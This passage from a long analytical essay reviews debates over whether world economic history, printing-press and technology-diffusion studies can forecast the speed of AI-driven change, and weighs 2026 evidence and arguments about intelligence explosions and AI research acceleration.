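Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, added a reason to distrust the shape of total output. An invention transforms the whole economy only if it affects a large sector. A superb improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most people worked on the land. Whether growth looks sudden or steady also depends on which goods are used to measure it. Howes cites figures from Gregory Clark in which the purchasing power of English wages, measured by what a farm labourer bought, fell after the Middle Ages and recovered only in the nineteenth century. Measured by what a middle-class American buys today, it rose steadily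 from about 1500.

### Christiano on simplicity and the modern data

Christiano's main reply is that if the data before 1500 are worthless, the choice between models depends on which was more plausible before looking at the data and on the better data since 1500. He finds continuous acceleration simpler, because a model with three eras needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. He argues that a model with twice as many parameters should be preferred only if it fits much better. In his view, people take the three eras seriously only because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that tradition is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel rejects.

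Garfinkel agrees this is a fair point but trusts the historians more than Christiano does, because their accounts draw on much more than estimates of world output, including evidence about energy, crops and institutions. He also doubts that a single equation could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers.

Christiano and Garfinkel also weigh the past differently. One commenter suggested that Christiano expects growth to speed up once every so many doublings of output, whereas Garfinkel's regressions give each year equal weight. In Roodman's series, output doubled almost nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. The last two centuries therefore make up less than 2 percent of the time but more than 40 percent of the doublings. Christiano estimates that the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 provides about a third of the evidence that bears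 on the dispute, so most of his case doesn't depend on it.

He says the data since 1500 clearly show continuous acceleration and that three plain exponentials fit them terribly. This is a good argument against an instant switch from one steady rate to another. It is weaker against Hanson's preferred model, in which the last change is very gradual, or against Garfinkel's transition, which also takes centuries. Garfinkel adds that the detailed shape of the curve is still uncertain. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. The spread of American crops also gave world population a boost that is unlikely to happen again.

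They disagree less about the future than these arguments suggest. Christiano wants to use history to rule out the strong assumption that the coming decades must resemble the recent past, not to show that an explosion is likely soon. He thinks a history of sudden revolutions would rule it out equally well.

### Roodman on the value of B

Roodman replies that Garfinkel often tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But output reaches infinity in finite time for any B above zero, so evidence against B = 1 may not count against an explosion. A smaller B does make doubling times shorten more slowly. After a doubling that takes 19 years, all later doublings together would take another 19 years if B = 1, about 41 if B = 0.55 and about 265 if B = 0.1.

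Garfinkel called this criticism completely valid. He had first tested B = 1 and then only partly revised the text. He also proposed a clearer standard, under which the smooth hypothesis would need a value of B not significantly below 0.5 in accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700. No such data exist, so for now the proposal mainly clarifies what the two sides disagree about.

Roodman also objected that "roughly proportional" growth is too vague to test. Any curve fits history if the analyst can attribute every discrepancy to error, so for a fair comparison each side must state how large and how independent the errors should be. Roodman has done this for the smooth curve, and his own tests show that it fits the nineteenth century poorly. He is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he knows of no simple equations that would generate them from the state of the economy. Hanson's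 curves, taken literally, imply that the beginnings of industry were already growing among foragers and took two million years to become visible.

A history of jumps would not make another acceleration unlikely either. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* notes that such a history raises the question of whether a still faster mode could follow. Garfinkel himself thinks that, given two past jumps, a forecaster should put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent, though below what the smooth curve implies. With only two cases, the exact figure depends heavily on the forecaster's starting assumptions, and it doesn't indicate when another jump would happen.

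## How quickly earlier information technologies changed societies

World output is too broad a measure to show how long a single invention took to matter. Many historians rank the printing press among the most important inventions, but Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, points out that economists have found no sign of its effect in figures for overall productivity or income per person. The proposed Information Threshold doesn't show the delay either, because it ranks societies by complexity, not by date. To measure the delay, a researcher needs to know when people adopted the tool and when something else changed because of it, with both dates more precise than the delay itself.

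### Changes that fit between two century marks

Seshat's coders record each region once a century. Suppose two imaginary kingdoms' information scores both rise from 2 to 8. Kingdom A reforms its record-keeping between 1250 and 1255, while Kingdom B takes from 1205 to 1295 to do so.

| Year | Kingdom A | Kingdom B |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 2 | 2 |
| 1220 | 2 | 3 |
| 1250 | 2 | 5 |
| 1265 | 8 | 6 |
| 1280 | 8 | 7 |
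| 1300 | 8 | 8 |

Seshat would contain only the first and last rows, which are the same for both kingdoms even though A changed 18 times as fast. The starting date matters too. If B had begun changing fifty years later, its recorded scores would be 2 in 1200, 5 in 1300 and 8 in 1400, and the same ninety-year change would seem to take two centuries.

Filling gaps in the data can make a change look faster or slower than it was. Suppose the evidence gives a score of 2 in 1200 and 8 in 1500, with nothing in between. Turchin repeats a polity's values until the record changes, which would give 2, 2, 2, 8 and a sudden jump. In one check, Shin's team drew straight lines between known values, which would give 2, 4, 6, 8 and steady growth. Uncertain dates can also make a change look gradual. If iron smelting arrived between 300 and 600 CE, roughly half of the 20 copies of the dataset will show it as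 present during that period, so their average will show it as half present for three centuries, even if smiths learned it within a decade.

A shorter time step would not help much, because for most early societies nobody has the evidence to say what changed from one decade to the next.

### Predicting record-keeping a century ahead

Turchin (2018) tested which variables best predict a region's information score a century later. He considered three reasons societies might develop writing: to keep official records, to send reliable messages across large territories, and to keep trade accounts. The table gives the main results. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. A standardized coefficient is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

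| Predictor | t-value, best linear model | Standardized coefficient, best nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Information score one century earlier | 18.73 | 0.75 |
| Information score two centuries earlier | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| Scores of societies with related languages | 3.67 | 0.03 |
| Money | 3.40 | 0.05 |
| Population | 2.15 | Left out |
| Specialized government | 1.83 | 0.06 |

The nonlinear model also includes a time trend and squared terms for money and the information score. Neither model includes territory, so the study does not support the idea that rulers adopted writing to reach distant provinces.

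The linear model explains 91 percent of the variation, but the many rows that repeat the previous century's values inflate that figure. When a region's coded values never change, its earlier values predict its later ones perfectly, whether scribes' practices stayed the same or historians lack evidence of a change. The ranking of the weaker predictors is also uncertain. The nonlinear model excludes population, but adding it back worsens the AIC by only 1.4 points, and Turchin treats differences below 2 as too small to matter. The evidence that larger populations create a need for records is therefore weaker than the linear model alone suggests.

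A lag can rule out some explanations, since a cause has to come before its effect. But the order in Seshat depends on where the century marks fall. If a kingdom adopted writing in 1190 and minted coins in 1210, writing would appear to come a century earlier, though the real gap was 20 years. So even a clear effect of money on record-keeping a century later doesn't show whether record-keeping responded within five years or ninety-five.

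Some third factor may also have driven both. Turchin describes an earlier study of another anthropological sample, which found more warfare where population was dense. When other researchers added variables such as metalworking and writing, the relationship reversed. Turchin sees signs of missing causes in his own results too, because the time trend and the information score from two centuries earlier both improve the predictions. He suggests that the older score may reflect a kind of social memory, which would help a society recover lost learning after a collapse. However, Wolpert and colleagues note that sorting values into broad categories can make a process seem to depend on its more distant past when it depends only on its present state. The information score has just 14 possible values, so some of the apparent memory could be an effect of this coarse scale.

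### Printing and the growth of European cities

Printing left much better records. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in 205 European cities. Over the same fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. Dittmar used population growth as a sign of prosperity, since hardly any cities have income figures. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not, taking account of size, universities, ports, rivers, political status and the security of property.

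Between 1400 and 1500, printing cities and cities without printing grew at about the same rate. Over the next century, the printing cities grew by 0.19 log points more, enough to make a printing city about 21 percent larger than a similar city that started at the same size.

Printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects which cities get a press but has no other influence on their later growth. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and nearly all the early printers were Germans, most of whom had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Before 1500 distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with growth, but afterwards nearer cities grew faster. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris,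 Venice and Wittenberg gave no significant result in the same test.

This method gives a much larger but very imprecise estimate of 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1 percent to more than 200 percent, so the result supports the claim that printing helped cities grow but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that printing cities did not grow at the expense of others. Dittmar offers some evidence for this assumption, which matters because cities of the time grew mainly by attracting migrants.

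Ports gained most from the printing press. In a sample restricted to ports, those with an early press grew to about four times the size of similar ports without one, though only 16 ports in the sample had presses. Dittmar detected little or no gain in inland cities. Ports probably gained more because printers produced hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates, which were most useful to merchants with access to cheap water transport.

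The study can date the effect only roughly, because historians' population figures for these cities come once a century until 1700. The extra growth came between 1500 and 1600, or about 24 to 124 years after 1476, when the average press in the sample opened. The data can't show whether most of it came early or late in that century.

More detailed records exist for the printing trade. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows the annual output of more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner-manager died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new printers entered the city and competition stayed higher. Annual data show which of these events came first. But the dataset describes how printers responded to one another, and a similar series for courts or town councils would be much harder to build.

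What people printed also mattered. Dittmar and Seabold found that printing for business education was associated with city growth, while Protestant printing was associated with changes in city institutions. These effects began at different times. The first printed arithmetic dates from 1478, whereas Martin Luther published his call for church reform in 1517, almost seventy years after Gutenberg's first press. The religious wars that followed destroyed some of the earlier gains. German presses cut their output by about 80 percent during the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, and many prosperous cities lost much of their population. The measured effect of printing in Germany would therefore be different in 1600 than in 1650.

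### How long technologies took to reach other countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Their 2008 draft put the average at 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

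These lags are estimates from curves and don't require a record of the first person to use a machine in each country. The method assumes that use of a technology follows much the same curve everywhere, but starts at different dates and reaches different heights. In simplified form:

log of use in country c at time t = I(c) + f(t − D(c))

Here f is the shared curve, D is the adoption lag and I is how intensively the country uses the technology. If one country's telephone use follows the same path as another's, but 20 years later and at half the level, its lag is 20 years longer and its intensity is half as great.

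Newer technologies have much shorter adoption lags. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) lists average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, 110 for steam and motor ships, 29 for synthetic fibre and 6 for the internet. An earlier set of estimates by Comin and Mestieri, in *Technology and Productivity Dynamics*, gives 119 years for spindles and 121 for ships. Individual figures can therefore shift by a decade between versions, but these revisions are small compared with the drop from over a century to less than a decade. Lags also vary widely between countries. The quickest tenth of countries adopted spindles within 51 years, and the slowest tenth took more than 171.

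The internet's average lag depends heavily on the start date. The figure uses 1983, a date that the Marginal Revolution post itself questions. Counting from 1969, when the first computers joined ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, would make the average lag 20 years. The 1983 network was also useful mainly to universities and the military, so its arrival in a country had little effect on most people there.

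*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, finds that rich and poor countries have grown closer in when they adopt technologies but further apart in how intensively they use them. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper puts the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 percent of that in advanced ones.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that for a typical technology, gaps between countries close by 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years, and that gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. Despite their apparent conflict, this finding and the previous one can both be true, because late adopters can catch up quickly at first and then settle at a lower level.

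A technology can be adopted long before its effects appear. Companies could buy computers from the early 1950s, but according to Dittmar, economists found no evidence until the mid-1990s that computer-based technology had raised productivity. That delay was about forty years, even though the period had annual statistics and far better records than any earlier society kept. The true delay may have been shorter, because some gains may have been too concentrated to show up in national totals. Printing's effect, for example, is absent from national figures but appears when researchers compare cities.

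### What has sped up

The clearest acceleration is in how soon a technology reaches other countries. Nineteenth-century inventions such as the telegraph and the railway often took many decades to arrive, while recent ones have taken far less time. There is much less evidence on the other stages.

| Technology | From invention to adoption | From adoption to a wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 205 European cities within about 50 years | Faster city growth, roughly 24 to 124 years later |
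| Computer | On sale from the early 1950s | Productivity gains undetected until the mid-1990s |
| Internet | 6 years in the average country, counting from 1983 | Not measured in the adoption studies |

There is no comparable data series for inventions, partly because they are hard to date. For example, a computer analysis of a document Gutenberg printed in 1456 found hundreds of versions of each letter. He may still have been casting only a few letters at a time. If so, other printers may later have worked out how to mass-produce type. Morris's 50-fold multiplier for electronic media measures how much better the media became, not how soon people invented or used them.

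Adoption within a country can also be slow. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press, and the first known printed instructions for making type appeared only in 1540. Among German cities that got their first press between 1517 and 1700, the average date was 1591, about 140 years after Gutenberg built his first press in Germany.

No dataset measures how quickly laws, schools or governments adapted to a long series of information technologies. Cities changed their institutions within decades of Luther's call for reform, which is fast even by modern standards. The widening gap in intensity of use gives some reason to doubt that institutions now adapt as quickly as machines spread, but the gap also reflects income and investment.

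### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

Dittmar's study covers hundreds of cities, which helps in estimating what printing did in Europe. But the cities with an early press all got the same invention from the same place within the same half-century, so printing is only one case for the broader question of how quickly information technologies change societies. The adoption studies cover up to 31 technologies, but these include spindles, ships and railways, which aren't information technologies. Only printing and the computer have reasonably well-dated evidence here of both adoption and a wider effect. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the two studies measured different effects.

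Later observers also chose which cases to count. Inventors in Avignon and Haarlem worked on printing at about the same time as Gutenberg, but their efforts led nowhere, and nobody includes them when calculating how long printing took to matter. Scholars disagree even about how much the successful technologies mattered. The historian Fernand Braudel counted printing among the three great technological revolutions between 1400 and 1800, while the economist Gregory Clark judged its effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small".

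Choosing cases in this way can create an apparent acceleration. A technology invented in 1780 could have taken 150 years to spread and still be on a list of major technologies today, but one invented in 1980 that will take just as long can't be on the list yet, so the recent entries are mostly ones that spread fast. This selection bias probably explains only part of the fall in adoption lags, because the internet reached almost every country within a generation and no earlier technology in these studies spread nearly as fast. The bias is a bigger problem for claims that social effects now arrive sooner, since a recent technology whose main effects haven't happened yet may not look important.

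## Whether past transitions can predict the speed of AI-driven change

Printing and the computer are only two cases, and people who forecast AI from the whole of human history have hardly more to work with. They usually rely on the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. Their argument has three premises:

1. Farming and industry were transitions of the same kind.
2. AI will bring another transition of that kind.
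3. Transitions of that kind have a typical speed.

If all three held, a forecaster could read the speed of the AI transition off the historical record.

### Whether the precedents belong together

The transitions to farming and industry are alike mainly in that both sped up growth. Their causes look different. Garfinkel suggests in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that human evolution may have driven most of the growth among foragers. Farming societies grew by clearing land, improving crops and accumulating capital such as draft animals, which nomadic people can't do to the same extent. Industrial economies added organized research. If the causes differ this much, the speed of one transition is weak evidence about the speed of the next.

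The choice of cases also partly determines the answer. People pick farming and industry because growth sped up afterwards, so growth always speeds up in the chosen cases. They leave out writing and printing because nobody can find a separate jump in world output after either.

Whether AI is more comparable to farming or to printing depends on what it will be able to do. A system that could take over most work, including research, would be like a new kind of worker. One that speeds up some office tasks would be more like earlier computers, and many economists reason from such cases. Forecasters can't use history to decide which comparison is right, because they have to predict AI's effect before they can choose the relevant cases.

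Hanson's fitted curves offer one way to look for a typical transition speed. On his parameters, the growth rate covered the middle 80 percent of its rise in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. Since change was slower in the distant past, it is fairer to compare each transition with the doubling time of the era before it. The transition to farming took about 1 percent of a forager-era doubling time, while the transition to industry took 47 percent of a farming-era one. The most recent doubling of world output took 19 years, so the farming precedent implies an AI transition of about eleven weeks and the industrial precedent implies one of about nine years.

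### What two cases can add to a forecast

Bayesian updating shows how much two cases should change the expectations of someone who starts without a view. Let p be the share of such transitions that are abrupt, and suppose every value of p from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at first. If k of n observed cases are abrupt, the probability that the next one is abrupt is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The last column gives the range that contains p with 90 percent probability.

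| Cases counted | Abrupt cases | Chance that the next is abrupt | Range for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5–95% |
| Farming and industry, both abrupt | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37–98% |
| Farming abrupt, industry gradual | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14–86% |
| Farming, industry and eight inventions with no visible jump | 2 of 10 | 25% | 8–47% |

The eight extra inventions are only an illustration, but someone who thinks AI resembles printing or the computer would want to count such cases. Calling the industrial transition gradual is also defensible, since it passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The forecast ranges from 25 to 75 percent depending on how the forecaster chooses and classifies cases, and better population figures for 1 CE wouldn't narrow that range much.

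Estimates of how much faster the next era would be have the same weakness. Hanson's factors of 246 for farming and 144 for industry look close, but two cases leave a wide range for the next factor. If the logarithms of such factors follow a bell curve with unknown centre and width, the 90 percent range is 10 to 3,500. Starting from Hanson's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, the new economy could double as slowly as every seven and a half months or as quickly as every sixteen hours. Adding Hanson's third factor, about 152 for the step from brain growth to foraging, would narrow the range to between 65 and 470, but most of the apparent precision would then come from the one case that isn't purely about economic growth.

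History can still correct overconfidence. Roodman points out in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that giving even slight weight to a hyperbolic model makes extreme outcomes noticeably more likely than a conventional forecast implies. Christiano would assign a significant chance of acceleration to each doubling of output, though a lower chance now, after decades of stagnation. He says that extrapolating history gives him "maybe, maybe not", and then considers what is happening in the technology itself.

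### A fast-growing part that overtakes the whole

If a small part of an economy keeps growing much faster than the rest, it eventually becomes most of the economy, and total output then grows nearly as fast as that part does. This piece of the historical argument doesn't depend on counting cases.

Suppose an AI sector produces 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total growth is then 3 percent plus the AI sector's share of output times 97 percent.

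| Year | AI sector | Everything else | AI share | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 111 | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 118 | 35.1% | 37.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51.3% | 52.7% |

Total growth rises from about 4 percent to over 50 percent in seven years, although neither part grows any faster than before. Ten years before the table begins, the AI sector would have been about a thousandth of one percent of output, too small to notice in national accounts. Steady output growth is therefore weak evidence that no such change is under way.

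This is not a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the total never quite doubles within a year. If the AI sector tripled every year instead, the result would depend on how fast the rest of the economy grew. If the rest grew at 3 percent a year, total output would grow about 2.2-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be slow. If the rest did not grow, as in the earlier example of AI output that triples every year, the takeoff would be fast.

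Christiano thinks farming fits this mechanism. Total food was the food people found plus the food they made, and growth could speed up once farmed food made up a large part of the total. He finds industry harder to explain because historians offer too many causes and no single new sector. Hanson's parameters support him. If industry had only added its output to that of farming, the growth rate would have gone through the middle 80 percent of its rise in about 40 years. In the fitted curve, this took more than ten times as long. The transition to farming was faster than simple addition implies, taking 2,400 years instead of about 5,800.

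For the AI sector in the table, simple addition gives between six and seven years. The same change would take less than three years if AI combined with the rest of the economy as farming did, and about 70 if it combined as industry did. These figures have all the weaknesses of the ancient data, but they show how much the timing depends on how a new sector combines with the old ones.

Simple addition assumes that more AI output can make up for a shortage of anything else, but computing has not worked that way. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling every two years. If the economic value of computing had grown in proportion, it would have far exceeded the value of everything else long ago. Instead, transistors became extremely cheap, and people kept spending most of their money on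 other things.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured a bottleneck of this kind in software development. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and any value below 1 means that each is worth much less without the other. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to this formula, if the two inputs start out equally important:

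output = (½ AI⁻³ + ½ human⁻³)^(−1/3)

When AI effort and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent, unless people also do more. An AI sector could therefore keep doubling every year and barely change total growth, as long as people have to do some essential part of the work.

Christiano expects something between these extremes. In his scenario, the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, adds about five percentage points to growth when it reaches a tenth of output, and adds ten points a year or two later. He thinks a fast takeoff by this route is unlikely, partly because AI and the rest of the economy still depend on each other.

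### What is different about AI

Farming spread as farmers had children and neighbours learned from them, and factories spread as fast as people could build them. Software can be copied almost at once, as long as there are computers to run it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

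AI may also speed up its own improvement. A better plough helped farmers feed more people, some of whom might eventually invent other tools. An AI system that finds a way to run AI more cheaply lets the same budget run more AI researchers that day. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

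Counting researchers can mislead, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a standard model implausibly predicts that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore treats the range of research tasks AI can do separately from how efficiently it does them. Garfinkel makes a similar objection to Kremer's theory of population and ideas. Taken literally, the theory implies that if the world of 10,000 BCE had held today's population, its foragers would soon have been innovating faster than people do now.

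Other features of AI could slow AI-driven change. New chips require years of manufacturing and construction, and a large training run can take three months or more. Institutions can also cause delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Neither population series nor Seshat's codes can show how these constraints would compare with the advantages of copying.

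### The case for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by better software, because companies can use it without waiting for new factories.

Their argument depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.5, that doubling leads to 1.5 further doublings, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each round is half as large as the one before, and progress fades.

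Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

The estimates use limited data on research done by people. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed and acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

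Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. In their model it requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that Epoch AI, a research organization, builds from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 and the last term at 6.5, so reaching the threshold requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. Even a true fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point.

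This result is sensitive to the return to research. At 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, which the estimated 9 percent would already exceed. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the usual equation for capability A, dA/dt = kAⁿ, which is hyperbolic when n is above 1, leaves out this important possibility. If dA/dt = A ln(A), A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date.

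In Ord's account, the most important factor is the generation time, meaning how long one round of improvement takes to produce the next. Suppose that each generation of AI takes three months, and that successive generations improve it by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Capability is then 1,024 times its starting level after a year and about 69 billion times after two. These gains are enormous, but they never become infinite, because only four rounds fit into a year. Capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero.

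The same reasoning partly explains why the doomsday curve for world population failed. A population can't keep doubling ever faster when children take years to grow up.

World history plays little part in this case for fast change. Ord's starting equation belongs to the same family as Kremer's, and Chan and colleagues use the growth of the research workforce as a comparison. But the important numbers, the estimates of r, come from recent AI research and don't depend on Kremer's population figures.

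### The case for slow change

Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors only by increasing their research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

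Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, however. The 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same years, a return of about 5 by the measure Chan and colleagues use. If transistors could have done chip research in proportion to their number, progress would have accelerated even as research productivity fell. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra research a more efficient AI system can do.

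Thorstad points out that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. He also stresses bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against improvement by a factor of many thousands, the claim Thorstad sets out to refute. It is weaker against a shorter burst, since a tenfold speed-up would still compress a decade of progress into a year.

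Thorstad's case against an explosion, like the case for one, relies mostly on modern records of research. The main exception is the failed population curve, which he uses to warn that rapid growth often levels off.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, rely on history much more. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. In their view, change can happen only as fast as people and organizations adapt, however good the technology gets. The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes are costly. It applies less well to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without persuading anyone outside. The argument also assumes that AI will need as much help from people as electric motors did.

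### Capability, adoption and output in 2026

AI's current effects are easier to date than anything in the historical databases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models. But a point on the index, like a point on Morris's scale, does not represent a fixed amount of anything useful.

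The acceleration is also uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures, most of them focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little early data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks like these, including AI research itself, without improving similarly at most paid work.

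Benchmarks can also reach the top of their scales, as Seshat's information score does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced results about 20 percent of the time on one research test in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

AI companies' internal records provide more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These figures come from the company, and they don't measure how much faster the work gets done, since AI may take over the easiest tasks first.

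People disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast. Anthropic had said it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, and the post interprets that required gain as about 40-fold.

The best outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This result fits Redwood's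 guess better than Anthropic's estimate, unless the gain from using AI had grown enormously in a few months.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes no new bottleneck will appear. METR saw none, but it was looking at a twofold speed-up, and a limit on computing power might start to matter only at a fivefold or tenfold one.

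Outside the AI companies, the effects of AI coding tools shrink at each step from writing code to people using the finished software. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 software developers and found that tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that developers completed only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

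These results are good evidence that faster work on one task can leave the final output nearly unchanged. They don't show how long this gap between task speed and final output will last. Firms may still be learning how to review and sell what AI produces, or people may already have as many apps as they want. The gap would also narrow if AI learned to do the reviewing.

In the wider economy, the measured effect is smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. That is less than 0.3 percent of extra output a year, whereas total growth in the sector example rises by almost 50 percentage points in seven years. Executives may be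 poor judges of a technology that changes this quickly, and the survey would miss gains that reach consumers without passing through a firm's accounts. Counts of AI users wouldn't measure those gains either, because they don't show how much each person uses AI, whether for a recipe or for a month's work.

### Questions that present-day data can answer

Current data can show whether AI is speeding up its own development, which no record of farming or steam could reveal. They can also show where the delay between capability and impact arises. In software, for example, researchers can follow the same developers from writing code to releasing it, and see that most of the gain from AI is lost before release. Seshat's data points are a century apart, so the invention of a new way of keeping records and all its consequences may fall between two of them.

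Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to measure how well one can replace the other. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. Either the experiment or the spending data would do more to settle the value of r than a better estimate of ancient growth.

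People can now also watch the fast-growing sector. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year at leading AI companies, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks this growth may be accelerating because of Anthropic. A sector that kept tripling each year would go from 0.1 percent of output to 1 percent in about two years, and to half of output a little over four years later. Forecasters can use revenue to check whether the sector is still on that path, but not to tell whether it will stay on it once customers have to spend a large part of their income on AI.
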